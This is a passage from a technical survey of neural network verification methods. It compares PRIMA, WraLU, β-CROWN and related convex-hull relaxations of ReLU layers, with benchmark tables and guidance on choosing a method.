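On one network with five layers of about 100 neurons, PRIMA computed the constraints for groups of neurons about 200 times as fast as an exact hull method. Its relaxations had a few percent more volume than the exact hulls, and on average about a third of the volume obtained by relaxing each neuron separately with a triangle. PRIMA also produced a quarter as many constraints as the exact method, which made the final linear programs faster to solve. For groups of four neurons, the exact method took several minutes per group and PRIMA took less than 50 milliseconds.

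The table gives results that Müller and colleagues reported in 2021 for four fully connected networks. It shows how many of the first 1,000 images of handwritten digits they verified on each network and the average time per image. The kPoly verifier implements k-ReLU, and OptC2V combines each ReLU with the affine map before it.

| Network | PRIMA | kPoly | OptC2V | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
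| 5 layers of 100 | 510 in 159 s | 441 in 307 s | 429 in 137 s | 842 |
| 8 layers of 100 | 428 in 301 s | 369 in 171 s | 384 in 759 s | 820 |
| 5 layers of 200 | 690 in 224 s | 574 in 187 s | 601 in 403 s | 901 |
| 8 layers of 200 | 624 in 395 s | 506 in 464 s | 528 in 3,451 s | 911 |

PRIMA verified the most images on all four networks, though it was not always the fastest. On the first network, DeepPoly verified about 16% of the images. PRIMA also used extra linear programs to tighten the neuron bounds, so the group hulls do not account for the whole gain over DeepPoly.

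PRIMA had mixed results against β-CROWN, a verifier that splits neurons into cases on a GPU. On one convolutional network, PRIMA verified 57 of 100 images and β-CROWN verified 43. On a second, PRIMA verified 43 of 100 and β-CROWN verified 46. PRIMA solved its linear programs on a CPU, which Müller and colleagues call its main bottleneck.

### ReLU hull approximation

*ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) presents WraLU, a faster way to bound the hull of a small group of neurons. Because ReLU is convex, its linear pieces already form the lower side of the hull, so WraLU only needs to find the upper side. It looks for planes through an edge of one lower piece and a vertex of the other, and keeps those with the whole set on one side.

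For the same two-neuron polytope, the first step adds only the output y₁. It tries 24 combinations of edges and vertices, which give nine different planes. Five of them are valid. Two are the lower pieces, and one is the side x₂ = 1.2. The other two give the upper bounds

2y₁ ≤ 2 + x₁ + x₂ and 2y₁ ≤ 2 + x₁ − x₂.

At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, these limit y₁ to 0.5, while the triangle allows 1. WraLU then repeats the procedure for y₂.

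In tests on random polytopes in two to four dimensions, WraLU was up to 30 times as fast as PRIMA's hull method and gave tighter sets with up to 30% fewer constraints. It handled up to eight dimensions within ten seconds. Ma and colleagues also built WraLU into PRIMA, which then verified a similar number of images in as little as half the time.

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extends the approach to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid. On the paper's benchmark of 100 samples, the new constraints verified over 40, compared with under 10 for single-neuron bounds. They also verified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. The project page again gives a limit of eight dimensions in ten seconds, but describes WraLU as efficient only up to about four, fewer than the 2024 paper reports.

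### Whole-layer hulls in current verifiers

None of the verifiers in these comparisons computes the hull of a whole wide layer. Müller and colleagues consider that hull intractable because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the abstract of the 2025 paper describes exact hulls as infeasible in most cases. Recent progress has come from constraints on small groups of neurons and from dividing the problem into cases. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* combines them by using PRIMA's constraints inside a search that splits unstable neurons.

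The ACAS Xu results do not show that vertex methods can compete with these tools. Zago and colleagues did not compare EPNM with PRIMA or β-CROWN, although both had appeared in 2021.

### Storage and linear programs compared

The next table compares the main options. For the vertex methods, it assumes a correct cutting step.

| Method | What it stores | Effect of one unstable neuron | Where linear programs enter |
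|---|---|---|---|
| One hull per layer | one list of points | up to one more dimension and possibly many more points | removing non-vertices, and finding edges unless facets are stored |
| Exact pieces as vertices | one list per piece | up to twice as many pieces | the same, but with far fewer points per program |
| Exact stars | one system of inequalities per piece | up to twice as many pieces, with one more inequality each | neuron bounds and the property |
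| Relaxed star | one system of inequalities | one coefficient and three inequalities | neuron bounds and the property |
| Hybrid zonotope | one system of equations | one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations | the property, with integer variables for exact neurons |
| Small-group hulls | one system of inequalities | one variable, its triangle and a share in the group constraints | neuron bounds and the property |

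### Which method to try first

Linear bounds are quick to compute and worth computing first, because they show how many neurons are unstable and may already prove the property. If they don't prove it, the following choices are reasonable. The thresholds are rough estimates from the counts above, not published limits.

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| At most about 15 unstable neurons in the whole network | exact stars, since there are at most 32,768 pieces |
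| About five inputs and many unstable neurons | exact pieces, as vertices or stars |
| About five inputs, but too many exact pieces | split the input, or merge pieces across the neurons with the smallest h |
| Layers of at most about eight neurons | one hull per layer |
| Many inputs and many unstable neurons | triangles, then small-group constraints, then splitting neurons |
| A few neurons cause most of the error | a hybrid zonotope that keeps those neurons exact |

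The limit of eight neurons for a single hull comes from the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. For n = 8, the cube has 6,561 split vertices, and the hull after ReLU has 256 vertices, which makes 32,640 pairs to test for edges. For n = 10, there are 523,776 pairs. A wider layer can still be manageable if most of its neurons are stable and the set entering it has few dimensions.

The choice can depend on the property being verified. A single hull is enough for a network with one hidden layer and a convex safe set. A property that compares outputs with inputs needs a method that keeps the input variables, such as stars or hybrid zonotopes. Exact pieces are better suited to a non-convex safe set.

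If the property may be false, the verifier should search for a counterexample before it computes any hull, because a hull cannot provide one.
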